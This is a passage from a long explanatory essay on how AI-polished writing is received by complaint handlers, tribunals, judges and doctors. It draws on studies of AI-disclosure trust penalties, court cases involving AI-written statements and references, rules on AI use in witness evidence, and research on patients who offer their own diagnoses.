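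Hiding AI use may damage trust more than disclosing it. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use. They also found that evaluators who liked technology penalised AI use slightly less, but they don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

AI help also seems to look worse than other help. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that people thought employees who used AI were less competent and less motivated. One experiment, described in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, had 1,215 participants and compared help from AI with help from a coworker and no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other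 groups, according to the team's earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024). In a hiring task, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did.

If handlers react the same way, a tenant who says "ChatGPT helped me write this" might do worse than one who says "my sister helped me write this", even if the letters are identical. The penalty may also depend on who the person is. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had reviewers assess identical computer code. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

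But unlike an employee, a tenant isn't paid for the skill and effort that go into a letter. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to doubts about whether using AI is normal, whether the person is committed to the work and whether the result is authentically theirs. A complaint handler has little reason to care how committed a tenant is to writing, but much more reason to ask whether the statements are really the tenant's, because AI assistants do change them.

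In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writers of several texts, then to rate them again after being told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of each text. Trust fell further as the percentage rose, and it fell more for letters and emails between people than for factual descriptions. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after hearing that AI had contributed 10% of it.

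Readers of factual texts more often worried about whether the author knew the subject. One pointed out that it was unclear whether the author had verified the information that AI supplied. That worry applies directly to "chronic respiratory disease", and hardly at all to "I rang repairs on 14 November". Many readers were also content with AI as an assistant, particularly when its share was small. (The readers rated each author twice, with the news about AI in between, so they could probably guess what the researchers were looking for. That may have exaggerated the changes.)

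### When people only suspect it

Complaint handlers are rarely told that a letter was written with AI, though they may suspect it when the writing is fluent. The most informative study of this situation is about university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI help but didn't use detectors to enforce the ban. By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector classed as mainly AI-written.

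Admissions essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays improved most. Yet Isley and colleagues found that each AI-written essay in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjusting for about 400 facts about the applicants and their applications. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points. On these figures, better writing offset about 1.1 points of the penalty, so AI polish seems to have hurt applicants more than it helped them.

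Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays and guess which ones AI had written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. The officers recorded their guesses on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Each step toward "very likely AI" was associated with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower, even after the researchers adjusted for an automated measure of quality. Whether AI had actually written the essay made no detectable difference to the quality rating once they accounted for the officer's suspicion.

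Officers also sometimes suspected the wrong people. Of the essays they suspected of being AI-written, the detector classed only 67.8% that way, in a sample that was half AI-written by design. Some applicants were therefore probably penalised for help they never had.

It is less certain that suspicion caused the low ratings. An officer might dislike an essay because it seems empty and then conclude that a chatbot wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes this pattern in book reviews, where no label had prompted reviewers to suspect AI. Those who did suspect it complained much more than others about shallow content and poor presentation. If complaint handlers think the same way, they may suspect AI in a pompous letter that the tenant wrote unaided, but not in a clear, AI-edited letter full of dates.

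Admissions officers also have more reason than complaint handlers to object to AI use. An application essay is partly a test of how well somebody writes, and these applicants had signed a statement that they hadn't used AI. Councils that publish prompts for writing a complaint with AI have little reason to treat its use as cheating. The penalty for suspected AI use should therefore be smaller for a complaint than for an application essay, although none of these experiments measured it.

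### When the reader is also an AI

Companies increasingly use language models to sort complaints and suggest remedies, so a model may be the next to read the tenant's complaint. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested how much such systems respond to style. Two models were told to keep every fact while rewriting 1,000 complaints about US financial companies in 36 social styles, which combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Three AI systems then chose between no remedy, a non-monetary remedy and a payment.

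The systems were slightly more generous to writing styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people, but how often they awarded money differed by at most 0.5 percentage points between groups. In a larger sample that included the complaints Priest had used for exploration, the biggest gap was 0.84 points.

A larger risk for individual complainants was that two people with the same problem could get different decisions by luck. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the systems made different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system and the set of rewrites. GPT-5-mini's decision changed at least once across the 36 versions for 22.9% of complaints. In the system Priest analysed in most detail, consistent effects of social style explained only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came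 from which model did the rewriting and how it happened to phrase things.

Facts affected the outcome far more than social style did. Priest had a model make two altered versions of each of 200 complaints. One added a documented bank error and a financial loss, and the other recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. The difference in outcome between these two versions was 49 to 387 times as large as each system's biggest gap between social styles. The exact multiple doesn't mean much, because it depends on how drastic the factual changes were, and these were drastic. Still, an assistant that replaces the tenant's three dates with "repeated efforts" removes the kind of facts these systems use.

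The bank errors Priest added were invented, and the systems rewarded them because they had no information beyond the text. They might reward an invented diagnosis for the same reason. A human handler can call the tenant to check, but a company that lets a model decide without any such check gives people a reason to exaggerate the facts as well as inflate their wording.

The rewrites also weren't perfectly faithful to the originals. Two other models checked a sample for factual changes that could affect the remedy. Claude Opus 5.5 found such a change in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but they agreed on which ones only slightly more often than chance. The changes mostly involved amounts, certainty, responsibility, and events or people. These changes don't explain the inconsistent decisions, which were almost as common among rewrites that neither model flagged.

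Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite, chronological style before the decision, much like editing everyone's complaint for clarity. This removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and status, but it reversed two of another system's gaps and didn't make individual decisions noticeably more consistent. The plain rewrites seemed to alter facts less often than the rewrites in social styles.

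Priest's results suggest that whether a complainant sounds old or well educated makes little difference to AI readers. None of the 36 styles was grandiose, so the results don't show how AI readers would respond to phrases like "a matter of the utmost gravity".

### An experiment on complaints

One experiment could test the main claims about human readers. Researchers would take complaints from closed cases and prepare three versions of each, one in the complainant's own words, one edited for clarity and one edited to inflate the wording. Half the copies would carry a note that an AI assistant had helped write them. Working case handlers from councils and ombudsmen would judge the copies, each seeing only one version of any complaint.

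Inflated edits of real complaints change the facts as well as the tone, so a handler who disliked one might be reacting to a missing date rather than the wording. The main inflated version should keep every fact and change only the wording. A separate version could leave out details and add an unsupported diagnosis, as the tenant's letter does, to show how much more harm that causes.

The researchers should measure more than whether handlers like the letter. They could time how long handlers take to read it, ask them what the person wants, when the repair failed and how likely it is that the events happened, and record what they would do next. Handlers might believe a letter without understanding it well, and a single rating would hide that.

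Closed cases have already been investigated, so researchers would know which complaints were well founded. If half of them were, the researchers could see whether a writing style makes handlers more accurate or just more suspicious of everybody.

The study would need about 200 complaint handlers, which is manageable. Three versions and two labelling conditions make six combinations, and each would need about 390 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. If each handler judged 12 complaints, there would be 400 judgements per combination. This treats the judgements as independent, which they wouldn't quite be, so a pilot should come first. A third label, saying that an advice worker had helped, would need another 100 handlers and would show whether they object to AI or to any help at all.

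If handlers understand and believe the clear edit more than the own-words account, the case for polish becomes much stronger. If they believe the inflated version less even though it keeps every fact, the style itself makes people less credible. The label matters most on the clear edit. Handlers would read the same letter with and without it, so if they believed the labelled copy less, the label would be the reason.

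## Courts and tribunals: when a person's own words are the evidence

If the council never fixes the wall, the tenant may end up in front of a tribunal and have to write both a submission and a witness statement. The submission argues the case, for example that the council had a duty to repair the wall and the tribunal should make it do so. The witness statement gives evidence, meaning what the tenant saw, heard and felt. A complaint letter can mix argument and evidence, but tribunals and many of the rules about AI treat them differently.

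A judge can check the law and the reasoning in a legal argument. If a tenant's submission relies on a real duty to repair, it makes no difference whether the tenant, a cousin or ChatGPT found it. But unless the council kept a record, the main reason to believe that a man came on 21 November and wiped the mould off is that the tenant was there, remembers it and will answer questions about it.

The wording of a statement also helps a judge weigh it. "About the second week of November" indicates how exact the memory is. Asking a tenant about the words "as a direct result" tests their reasons for blaming the mould if they chose those words, but if an AI assistant chose them, the question mostly tests whether the tenant read the statement before signing it.

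In England and Wales, a witness statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable, but solicitors usually prepare it. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the body that advises on civil procedure, explains the stricter rules for trials in the Business and Property Courts. A lawyer there may draft the statement, but is responsible for making sure that its content comes from the record of what the witness said and does not go beyond it.

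### The brother who didn't mention he was a brother

The best-known case about an apparently AI-written personal statement is DPP v Khan, decided in the Australian Capital Territory in 2024. Majad Khan had pleaded guilty to his part in a fraud in which buyers paid for $63,600 worth of e-cigarettes with envelopes of paper made to look like cash. Before sentencing, he submitted several character references, including one from his brother.

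Khan's brother wrote that he had known Khan "personally and professionally for an extended period", and praised his "strong aversion to disorder" and his efforts to keep streets and driveways clean. LSJ's *ChatGPT infiltrates Australian courtroom* reports that Justice David Mossop would have expected him to mention that they were brothers. Mossop found the vague, repetitive praise for cleaning "strongly suggestive of the involvement of a large language model". Khan's lawyer said that somebody had used computer translation instead, and Mossop accepted that something might have been lost in translation.

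According to SemantisAI's summary of *DPP v Khan*, the judge gave a personal reference little weight because he had no evidence of how it was written and couldn't tell how far to rely on it. He said it was "clearly inappropriate" to use language models for personal references in sentencing, and that lawyers should ask how a reference was prepared.

Khan received a suspended prison sentence and a $6,000 fine. He had other references that raised no such concerns, so it's impossible to say whether this one affected his sentence. Part of the problem was also what the reference left out. A brother's reference that never mentions growing up together is weak evidence, even if he wrote every word himself.

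### Remorse from a chatbot

In February 2026, Judge Tom Gilbert in Christchurch, New Zealand, sentenced a woman who had burned down her rented house and later bitten a police officer. She had submitted two letters of apology, one to him and one to the victims. Gilbert asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse to a judge. He told the court it was immediately apparent that her letters were AI-generated, "albeit with tweaks around the edges", according to the ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*. She admitted that she had used AI to help write them.

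Gilbert said "I don't think poorly of her for using AI" and added that not everybody is equally good with words, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*. But he thought that using it for an apology "undermines the sentiments", and that a computer-generated letter did little to show that remorse was genuine. He took 5% off her sentence for remorse; her lawyer had asked for 10%. Landymore's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop* quotes him as saying that even 5% "might be viewed as reasonably generous".

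The cost is easy to work out. Gilbert started from 45 months and took off 15% for the guilty pleas, 20% for background and mental health and 5% for remorse, which leaves 27 months. With 10% for remorse it would have been 24.75, so the disputed part was worth a little over two months. (That would still have been just over the two-year limit for home detention, which her lawyer was seeking.)

The two months can't be called a penalty for using AI, because lawyers often ask for more than they get, and the woman had offered to pay reparation but had saved nothing towards it since pleading guilty. Nobody knows what sentence she would have received if she had written a clumsy letter by hand.

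The case is also a poor guide to complaints. An apology is convincing partly because the person made the effort to find the words, and the prosecutor criticised the loss of that effort while accepting that the woman might still be sorry. A tenant's complaint about a wet wall doesn't depend on effort in the same way, because the wall is wet regardless of how much effort went into the letter.

### The judge who loved the AI

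An Arizona judge reacted very differently in 2025. Gabriel Horcasitas had killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage shooting, and Pelkey's sister used AI to make a video in which her brother's likeness addressed Horcasitas and forgave him. "I loved that AI," Judge Todd Lang said, according to Futurism. He felt the forgiveness was genuine because it reflected what he had heard that day about Pelkey's character.

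Lang still sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI delivers victim-impact statement in US* (2025) reports that this was a year more than prosecutors wanted, while Futurism puts the difference at a year and a half. So the video doesn't seem to have led to the leniency its words might suggest.

Everyone in the courtroom knew that Pelkey wasn't speaking, so Lang didn't have to guess how someone had produced a document, as Mossop did. Lang had also heard about Pelkey's character from other sources. The case is therefore a counterexample to the claim that judges react badly to anything made with AI.

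The Pelkey case isn't much of an argument for AI-written evidence, though. For a statement to be faithful to a speaker, the speaker must be willing to stand behind it when questioned, and Pelkey had died. His family may have judged correctly what he would have said, but Lang's warm response shows how readily a listener can attribute words to a person when someone else chose them.

### When witnesses without lawyers use ChatGPT

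Godwin v Godwin, an English High Court case from 2026, is closer to the tenant's situation. Two brothers disagreed about how to lay their father's body to rest, and neither had a lawyer. The defendant and his former wife disclosed in their witness statements that they had used a "digital assistant", meaning ChatGPT, for grammar, spelling and presentation. Both claimed that it hadn't added, removed or rearranged any words.

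Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* quotes the judge's reasons for doubting this. He didn't have the first drafts. He thought "digital assistant" was an odd phrase for anyone to use, and couldn't rule out that ChatGPT had supplied it or that the defendant was trying to obscure what he had done. He also saw "no good reason" for two sophisticated people to use ChatGPT when their word processors could check spelling. So he couldn't be sure the statements were in their own words, and approached their evidence cautiously.

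Some of this seems harsh, since plenty of sophisticated people use ChatGPT to check their grammar, and its use here was at least disclosed. But the judge already had other reasons for caution about the defendant, and the use of AI only added to them. His reasoning also leaves room for someone with a stronger need for AI help, such as a tenant with dyslexia.

The missing drafts were probably the most avoidable problem. If the tenant keeps the rough version, a judge who doubts the polished one can compare the two.

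An earlier account also helped a prosecution survive an appeal in 2026. The only prosecution witness in an English rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, and their phone contained likely questions with suggested answers. The trial judge stopped the case. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, partly because the witness had recorded a police interview long before using AI. The jury could see the AI material and judge the later answers against it. The court still said that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from preparing their evidence with AI, and that a judge might have to consider excluding such evidence in an extreme case.

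### What the rules allow

New South Wales has some of the strictest rules. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) forbid using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits (sworn written statements), witness statements and character references. People also can't use it for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's evidence, and each document must state that AI wasn't used in these ways. These rules took effect in February 2025 and also apply to people without lawyers. The Local Court of New South Wales, the state's lower-level court, adopted them from January 2026 in its *Practice Note Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

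NCAT, the state's tribunal for everyday disputes, including those between tenants and landlords, has its own version of the rules, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025). It bans the same rephrasing but doesn't require a declaration that nobody used AI. A tenant could ask an assistant for a chronology, a summary of documents or a draft submission, as long as somebody checks the submission's references. AI can also be used to correct spelling and grammar, transcribe or translate if it adds no substantive content.

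On a natural reading, this rules out using the inflated edit of the tenant's account as a witness statement. It also rules out most of the clear edit, which keeps every fact but rewords and reorders sentences. A prompt that a British council recommends for complaints could therefore produce a statement that breaks an Australian tribunal's rules.

A ban this broad hurts people who write badly by denying them a kind of help that wouldn't mislead anyone. They still have a decent alternative, which is to describe what happened aloud and let software transcribe it. The statement might ramble, but it would be in their own words, and they could include a separate AI-made chronology with their submission to help the tribunal follow it. Attaching the chronology to the statement would require permission, which the tribunal gives only in exceptional cases. The Tenants' Union's *NCAT's procedural direction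 about Generative AI* (2026) warns that asking for permission might not be worth the trouble.

By contrast, Queensland's equivalent tribunal, QCAT, doesn't rule out using chatbots for a witness statement. It accepts that they can sometimes help with structure, grammar, tone and vocabulary, but reminds people that the words are the witness's evidence and that the witness must make sure they are all accurate. It also warns that chatbots don't separate facts from inferences and opinions.

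The New South Wales chief justice, Andrew Bell, has called his court's approach to generative AI more cautious than that of other jurisdictions and said he was "unapologetic about this", according to Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive gen AI rule*. But in his November 2025 *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*, he invited lawyers to comment on the rules.

England and Wales may be moving towards disclosure of AI use. The Civil Justice Council's interim report proposed that lawyers should declare that they hadn't used AI to generate or rephrase a trial witness's evidence. Consultation respondents disagreed about whether statements needed new safeguards, since witnesses already sign a statement of truth and face cross-examination. On 30 October 2026, Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* reported that the Council had recommended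 declaring the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. The Council wants a new practice direction, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. This is only a recommendation, and the existing own-words rule still applies.

A duty to declare AI use would let judges know what to ask about without banning harmless help. But it would put honest people at a disadvantage. In the workplace experiments, people trusted somebody less after learning that the person had used AI. Anyone who didn't declare it might avoid that loss of trust. According to the Doughty Street article, people and software probably can't reliably identify AI use in legal documents, and there could be side disputes over who used what.

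### Statements that sound alike

An older American decision offers a fair way to deal with suspicious wording. In Matter of R-K-K- (2015), the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from US immigration judges, considered an asylum claim whose written account closely resembled one from a different case. The Board allowed judges to count such similarities against an applicant's credibility, but only after taking three steps:

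1. Tell the applicant which similarities seem significant.
2. Give the applicant a reasonable chance to explain them.
3. Consider the explanation together with everything else in the case.

When the Board decided this, two strangers who described their persecution in the same sentences had probably used the same preparer or copied from the same document. Now they might only have used the same chatbot, so shared phrases have become weaker evidence of a made-up story, much as misused legal terms have become weaker evidence of a persistent complainant. Shared facts are still suspicious, because a common writing style doesn't explain why two unconnected applicants would report the same injuries in the same order on the same date.

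A judge can also compare a statement with the person's other writing. When a US lawyer apologised for invented citations with a metaphor about ancient scribes, the judge noticed that the style "differed markedly" from that of a letter the lawyer sent three days later, which was full of typing errors. Above the Law's *Judge Trolls Lawyer Over Flowery Excuses For AI Hallucinations* points out that a lawyer may write more grandly when defending his own reputation. A tenant who writes "persistent dyspnoea" in a statement but not in text messages to the repairs team could face the same suspicion, and should get the same chance to explain.

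### What the tenant can say about the breathlessness

Courts generally let ordinary witnesses describe what they perceived but rely on experts for opinions that require medical training. US cases about veterans' benefits make this distinction unusually clear, because veterans often have to describe an injury or illness that nobody recorded properly at the time.

In Layno v. Brown (1994), the court that reviews veterans' claims held that people without medical training can give evidence about what they know through their own senses, including symptoms. Such evidence is competent, meaning the decision-maker has to consider it and then decide separately whether to believe it.

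Jandreau v. Nicholson (2007) concerned a veteran who said he had dislocated his shoulder in army training, and whose service medical records a fire had destroyed. A lower court had thought that only medical evidence could establish the diagnosis. The federal appeals court disagreed, and held that a layperson's evidence can be enough when:

- the condition is one a layperson can identify (the court's example was a broken leg, as opposed to a form of cancer)
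- the person is reporting what a doctor diagnosed at the time
- the person describes symptoms that support a later diagnosis by a medical professional.

The inflated edit's "chronic respiratory disease" fails the first two tests, because a layperson can't recognise it as they could a broken leg, and no doctor has diagnosed it. The tenant's own words could still pass the third. If a doctor later diagnoses asthma, it may help to know that the breathlessness was new, was worst in the mornings and eased during four days away from the flat. The edit leaves out the morning pattern and the improvement away from the flat, which might have supported a diagnosis.

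| The tenant's own words | The inflated edit | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I get out of breath on the stairs now" | "persistent dyspnoea" | Still a symptom, but in a word the tenant may not be able to explain |
| No diagnosis | "chronic respiratory disease" | A medical opinion from somebody who can't give one |
| "Might be the mould, I don't know" | "As a direct result" | An opinion about the cause, which needs a doctor |
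| "I was better at my sister's at Christmas" | Nothing | A useful fact has gone |

A court that applies strict rules of evidence might refuse to admit the diagnosis and the claim about its cause. Many tribunals and small-claims courts have looser rules and would probably read both but give them little or no weight, which leaves the tenant in much the same position.

The harm could then spread to the tenant's other claims, as it could when a complaint handler rings to check. Under questioning at the hearing, the tenant has to admit that nobody diagnosed the disease and that the mould is only in the back bedroom. After hearing both admissions, a judge may start to wonder whether the date of the repair visit is right.

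These veterans' cases don't bind a housing tribunal, and they come from a benefits system that is fairly generous to claimants. But the approach they suggest, describing the symptom and leaving the diagnosis to a doctor, would work almost anywhere.

### Witnesses who talk above their usual register

Experiments on courtroom speech from the 1970s suggest how listeners might react to a witness with borrowed vocabulary. The anthropologist William O'Barr, the lawyer John Conley and their colleagues at Duke University studied recordings of real trials and noticed that some witnesses got words or grammar wrong when they tried to speak more formally than they were used to. The team called this hypercorrect speech. O'Barr's *Linguistic Evidence* (1982) describes an experiment in which people heard the same testimony in either a hypercorrect or an ordinary formal style. Listeners found the hypercorrect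 witness less convincing, competent, qualified and intelligent.

An AI-written statement usually has no such mistakes, so on paper it is closer to the formal style, which did better. But a tenant who stumbles over a word from the statement, such as "dyspnoea", or misuses it when answering a question, then sounds hypercorrect.

Another finding from the same research programme favours the AI rewrite. In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* (1978), Bonnie Erickson, O'Barr and colleagues compared direct testimony with a "powerless" version containing hedges, hesitations and empty intensifiers. People found the powerless witness less credible. "Might be the mould, I don't know" is a hedge, so an assistant that removes it might make the tenant more believable, at least at first. But the powerless version combined several of these features, so it was very different from a complaint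 that expresses one honest doubt about a medical cause.

Confidence can also hurt a witness's credibility if they turn out to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had mock jurors judge one witness who was confident about everything and one who was less sure about a particular detail. The jurors first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both had got that detail wrong, they preferred the one who had admitted doubt. If a doctor finds that the tenant's breathlessness comes from a heart problem, the tenant won't lose credibility for having said it "might be the mould", but will have made a false claim if the complaint says "as a direct result".

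### Legal language in an argument

The tenant can word a submission much more freely, because nobody expects it to be personal recollection. Research suggests that plain English works better there. In *Legalism v. Plain English*, Robert Benson and Joan Kessler (1987) gave a few dozen appellate judges and court research attorneys in Los Angeles passages from legal briefs, some in legalese and some in plain English. The readers found the legalese weaker and less persuasive, and thought less of the lawyers who had written it.

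Later studies also found a preference for plain English. In *Persuading Judges* (2010), Sean Flammer asked judges across the United States to choose between versions of the same passage. Almost 300 replied, and about two-thirds preferred plain English to legalese. In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson found that lawyers understood and remembered less of a contract in legalese than of a simplified one. The lawyers also thought the simplified contract would be just as enforceable.

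It's less clear that style decides cases. In *Does the Readability of Your Brief Affect Your Chance of Winning an Appeal?* (2011), Lance Long and William Christensen compared the readability of hundreds of appeal briefs with the results and found no significant link. Their formulas relied mainly on the length of words and sentences, which is a crude measure of clarity. A judge may also dislike a lawyer's prose and still apply the law correctly. All of these studies concern professional legal writing, so they can't settle how a judge reacts to "wilful negligence" from a tenant, but they give little reason to think the phrase would help.

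How a person organises an account may matter more than the vocabulary. For *Rules versus Relationships* (1990), Conley and O'Barr studied people who represented themselves in US small-claims courts. Some organised their accounts around a rule or agreement that the other side had broken, and judges could deal with these easily. Others talked about relationships and personal history, and judges often found these accounts full of irrelevant detail. The tenant's rough draft, which mentions the sister and the son, is closer to the second kind.

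A chatbot is good at reorganising such a story into an argument, and judges seem to appreciate the result. According to CMS, England's most senior judge, Baroness Carr, told a House of Lords committee in June 2026 that many judges found AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers "more helpful, easier to digest" than unassisted ones. This is a second-hand impression without figures to support it, but it comes from judges who also have to deal with AI's mistakes, and it fits the accounts of people who have won in court after preparing with a chatbot.

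### Cases that don't exist

The most notorious of those mistakes is the invented citation, in which a chatbot cites a realistic-looking case that doesn't exist, or attributes something to a real case that isn't in it. People without lawyers have a hard time catching these. *Another judge rails against GenAI use* (Kanapathippillai, 2025) describes an Australian case in which a man without a lawyer applied to annul his bankruptcy with an application full of fake citations.

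Courts have become less forgiving. In Taiwo v Homelets of Bath (2025), the English High Court treated false citations as equally unacceptable from people without lawyers and from professionals, although the penalties differ, CMS reports. In Queensland, a person without a lawyer may face an adjournment and perhaps an order to pay costs, according to Hearsay. For the tenant, an adjournment could mean another winter in the back bedroom. Australia's federal review tribunal can refuse to rely on AI output that nobody has proved accurate, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings*.

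A fake citation doesn't always decide a case. Carter Newell's *The Chatbot Made Me Do It* (2026) describes a New South Wales workers' compensation appeal that included undisclosed AI submissions and fake citations but failed on jurisdictional grounds. Under the English guidance for judges, a judge who suspects that someone used a chatbot should first ask what checks they made and tell them that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

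This is still a lot to expect of the tenant, since lawyers also get it wrong. According to CMS, an English court found in May 2026 that the law firm Pinsent Masons had relied on AI-generated content that included invented material, and then on an AI-generated letter explaining the error.

The New South Wales guidelines for judges list both invented citations and "non-specific, repetitive language" as red flags for improper AI use. A judge may fairly ask about either, but they need different responses because anyone with access to a legal database can confirm within minutes that a case doesn't exist, while nobody can tell from vague language alone who wrote it.

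The New South Wales rules require anyone who uses AI for a submission to verify that every legal reference exists, is accurate and is relevant. The Supreme Court bars people from using generative AI for that check, while the tribunal allows it if they also check another way. A tenant who wants an order for repairs may be able to avoid the check, since a short submission with the dates of the calls and photographs of the wall might not need to cite any cases.

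## Doctors: does clinical wording inform them or put them on guard?

The tenant has to describe their breathing problems to a doctor long before any tribunal hearing. In a consultation, the doctor can ask what the tenant means by "dyspnoea" and listen to their chest, so a badly chosen word may do less harm there than in a witness statement. It could do more harm in an online message, because a nurse or receptionist may decide from the text alone how soon the tenant gets an appointment.

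Clinical wording can give a doctor exact information quickly, but it can also suggest that the patient has already settled on an illness and only wants it confirmed. Researchers have studied that second effect for more than 20 years, but nearly always in patients who talked about something they had read, rather than patients whose words AI had rewritten.

### Patients with printouts

Murray, Lo and colleagues (2003) surveyed 1,050 US doctors in the winter of 2000–01 for *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*. Three-quarters thought the growth of online health information was good, and 85% had seen a patient bring some to an appointment. About 430 doctors described the last time this had happened. Nine in ten of them thought the patient wanted their opinion on the information, 31% thought the patient wanted a new drug, 26% a test and 13% a referral.

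Overall, 38% of these doctors thought the information had improved their relationship with the patient, and 8% thought it had worsened it. The table shows how the 8% figure varied.

| What the doctor reported | Relationship got worse if yes | Relationship got worse if no |
|---|---|---|
| The patient was challenging my authority | 35% | 3% |
| The patient's request wasn't appropriate for their health | 25% | 1% |
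| The information was inaccurate | 19% | 5% |
| The patient wanted a test, referral or new drug, not just an opinion | 14% | 3% |

When Murray and colleagues considered all the factors together, the doctor feeling challenged had the strongest link with a worse relationship, with odds about 15 times higher. The confidence interval is very wide (5.5 to 40.5) because only about 30 doctors reported a worse relationship. The accuracy of the patient's information wasn't among the four factors that remained in the final analysis, so a patient with correct information could still irritate the doctor by seeming to challenge them.

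It's less clear that irritation changed what doctors did. They turned down 34% of the patients who seemed to be challenging them and 15% of the others, but differences in the requests may explain that gap. Inappropriate requests, inaccurate information and the doctor's specialty each independently predicted a refusal, though an irritated doctor may also be quicker to decide that a request is inappropriate.

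The survey relied on doctors' memories of their own appointments, and a doctor might remember a visit that went badly as a challenge. Nobody recorded what the patients said, so we can't tell whether a patient holding a printout asked "is this worth considering?" or announced "I have this."

Family doctors in Toronto were more negative in the focus groups reported in *Are Physicians Ready for Patients With Internet-Based Health Information?* (Ahmad et al., 2006). They thought online information often left patients confused, distressed or inclined to diagnose themselves. Most felt obliged to help patients interpret it, but often did not welcome the extra work.

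*Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Tan and Goonawardene, 2017) reviewed research from 2000 to 2015. It found that patients' online health research can improve their relationship with their doctor, depending on whether they discuss it with the doctor and how well the two got on before.

An AI rewrite can prevent that discussion by hiding the tenant's research. If the tenant says "I asked ChatGPT and it mentioned asthma, is that possible?", the doctor knows where the idea came from and can deal with it. If the rewrite replaces that question with "chronic respiratory disease", the doctor sees a conclusion but can't tell where it came from.

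### What doctors hear in a suggested diagnosis

Stivers (2002), in *Presenting the problem in pediatric encounters*, examined how parents tell a doctor what is wrong with their child. Some describe only symptoms, such as a rash all over the body. Others add what Stivers calls a candidate diagnosis, for example that the child probably has an ear infection because she has been in pain.

The study used recordings of 360 visits to 14 doctors, according to *Pediatricians may feel pressured to prescribe antibiotics when parents imply a diagnosis*, a summary from AHRQ, the US health agency that supported the research. Parents gave only symptoms in 52% of cases and named a possible diagnosis in 16%. In another 10%, they implied a diagnosis by mentioning a characteristic symptom, such as the "barky" cough that suggests croup.

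When a parent opened with only symptoms, doctors usually went straight to questions or an examination and announced their findings later. If the parent suggested a diagnosis, doctors tended to confirm or reject it and to discuss whether the child needed antibiotics. Stivers argues that a parent who offers a diagnosis can sound as though they want the doctor to confirm and treat it, and that doctors may take this as pressure to prescribe. In this study, 82% of the suggested diagnoses were ones doctors typically treat with antibiotics.

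The 2014 review *How communication affects prescription decisions in consultations for acute illness in children* points out that much of what clinicians take for resistance is parents giving or asking for more information. A parent might also name an illness to show they had a good reason to come.

A later English study, *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children* (Cabral, Horwood and colleagues, 2019), found little sign that parents affect the treatment by mentioning an illness or symptom that might suggest a need for antibiotics. It analysed 56 video-recorded consultations about coughs and similar infections. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in two of the 15 consultations where the parent made such a mention (13%) and in ten of the other 41 (24%). The sample is too small to show that such mentions make antibiotics less likely,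 but it provides no evidence that they make them more likely. In 11 of the 12 prescriptions, the clinician linked the decision to something specific, such as sounds in the chest or yellow phlegm.

The English clinicians may have been harder to pressure into prescribing than the American ones, since US doctors were prescribing a lot of antibiotics at the time. Cabral and colleagues also found that 11 parents suggested a virus, which antibiotics don't treat, so suggesting a diagnosis can even reassure a doctor that the parent isn't seeking a prescription.

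"Chronic respiratory disease" is a candidate diagnosis too, but it doesn't point to one treatment. If the letter also blames "toxic mould", the doctor may read it as a request for medical evidence to use against the council. The tenant may need that evidence later, but a doctor who starts to wonder about the tenant's motives has less attention for the tenant's lungs. Writing "might be the mould, I don't know" raises the same possible cause and makes it easier for the doctor to look for others.

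### Seeming ill in the right way

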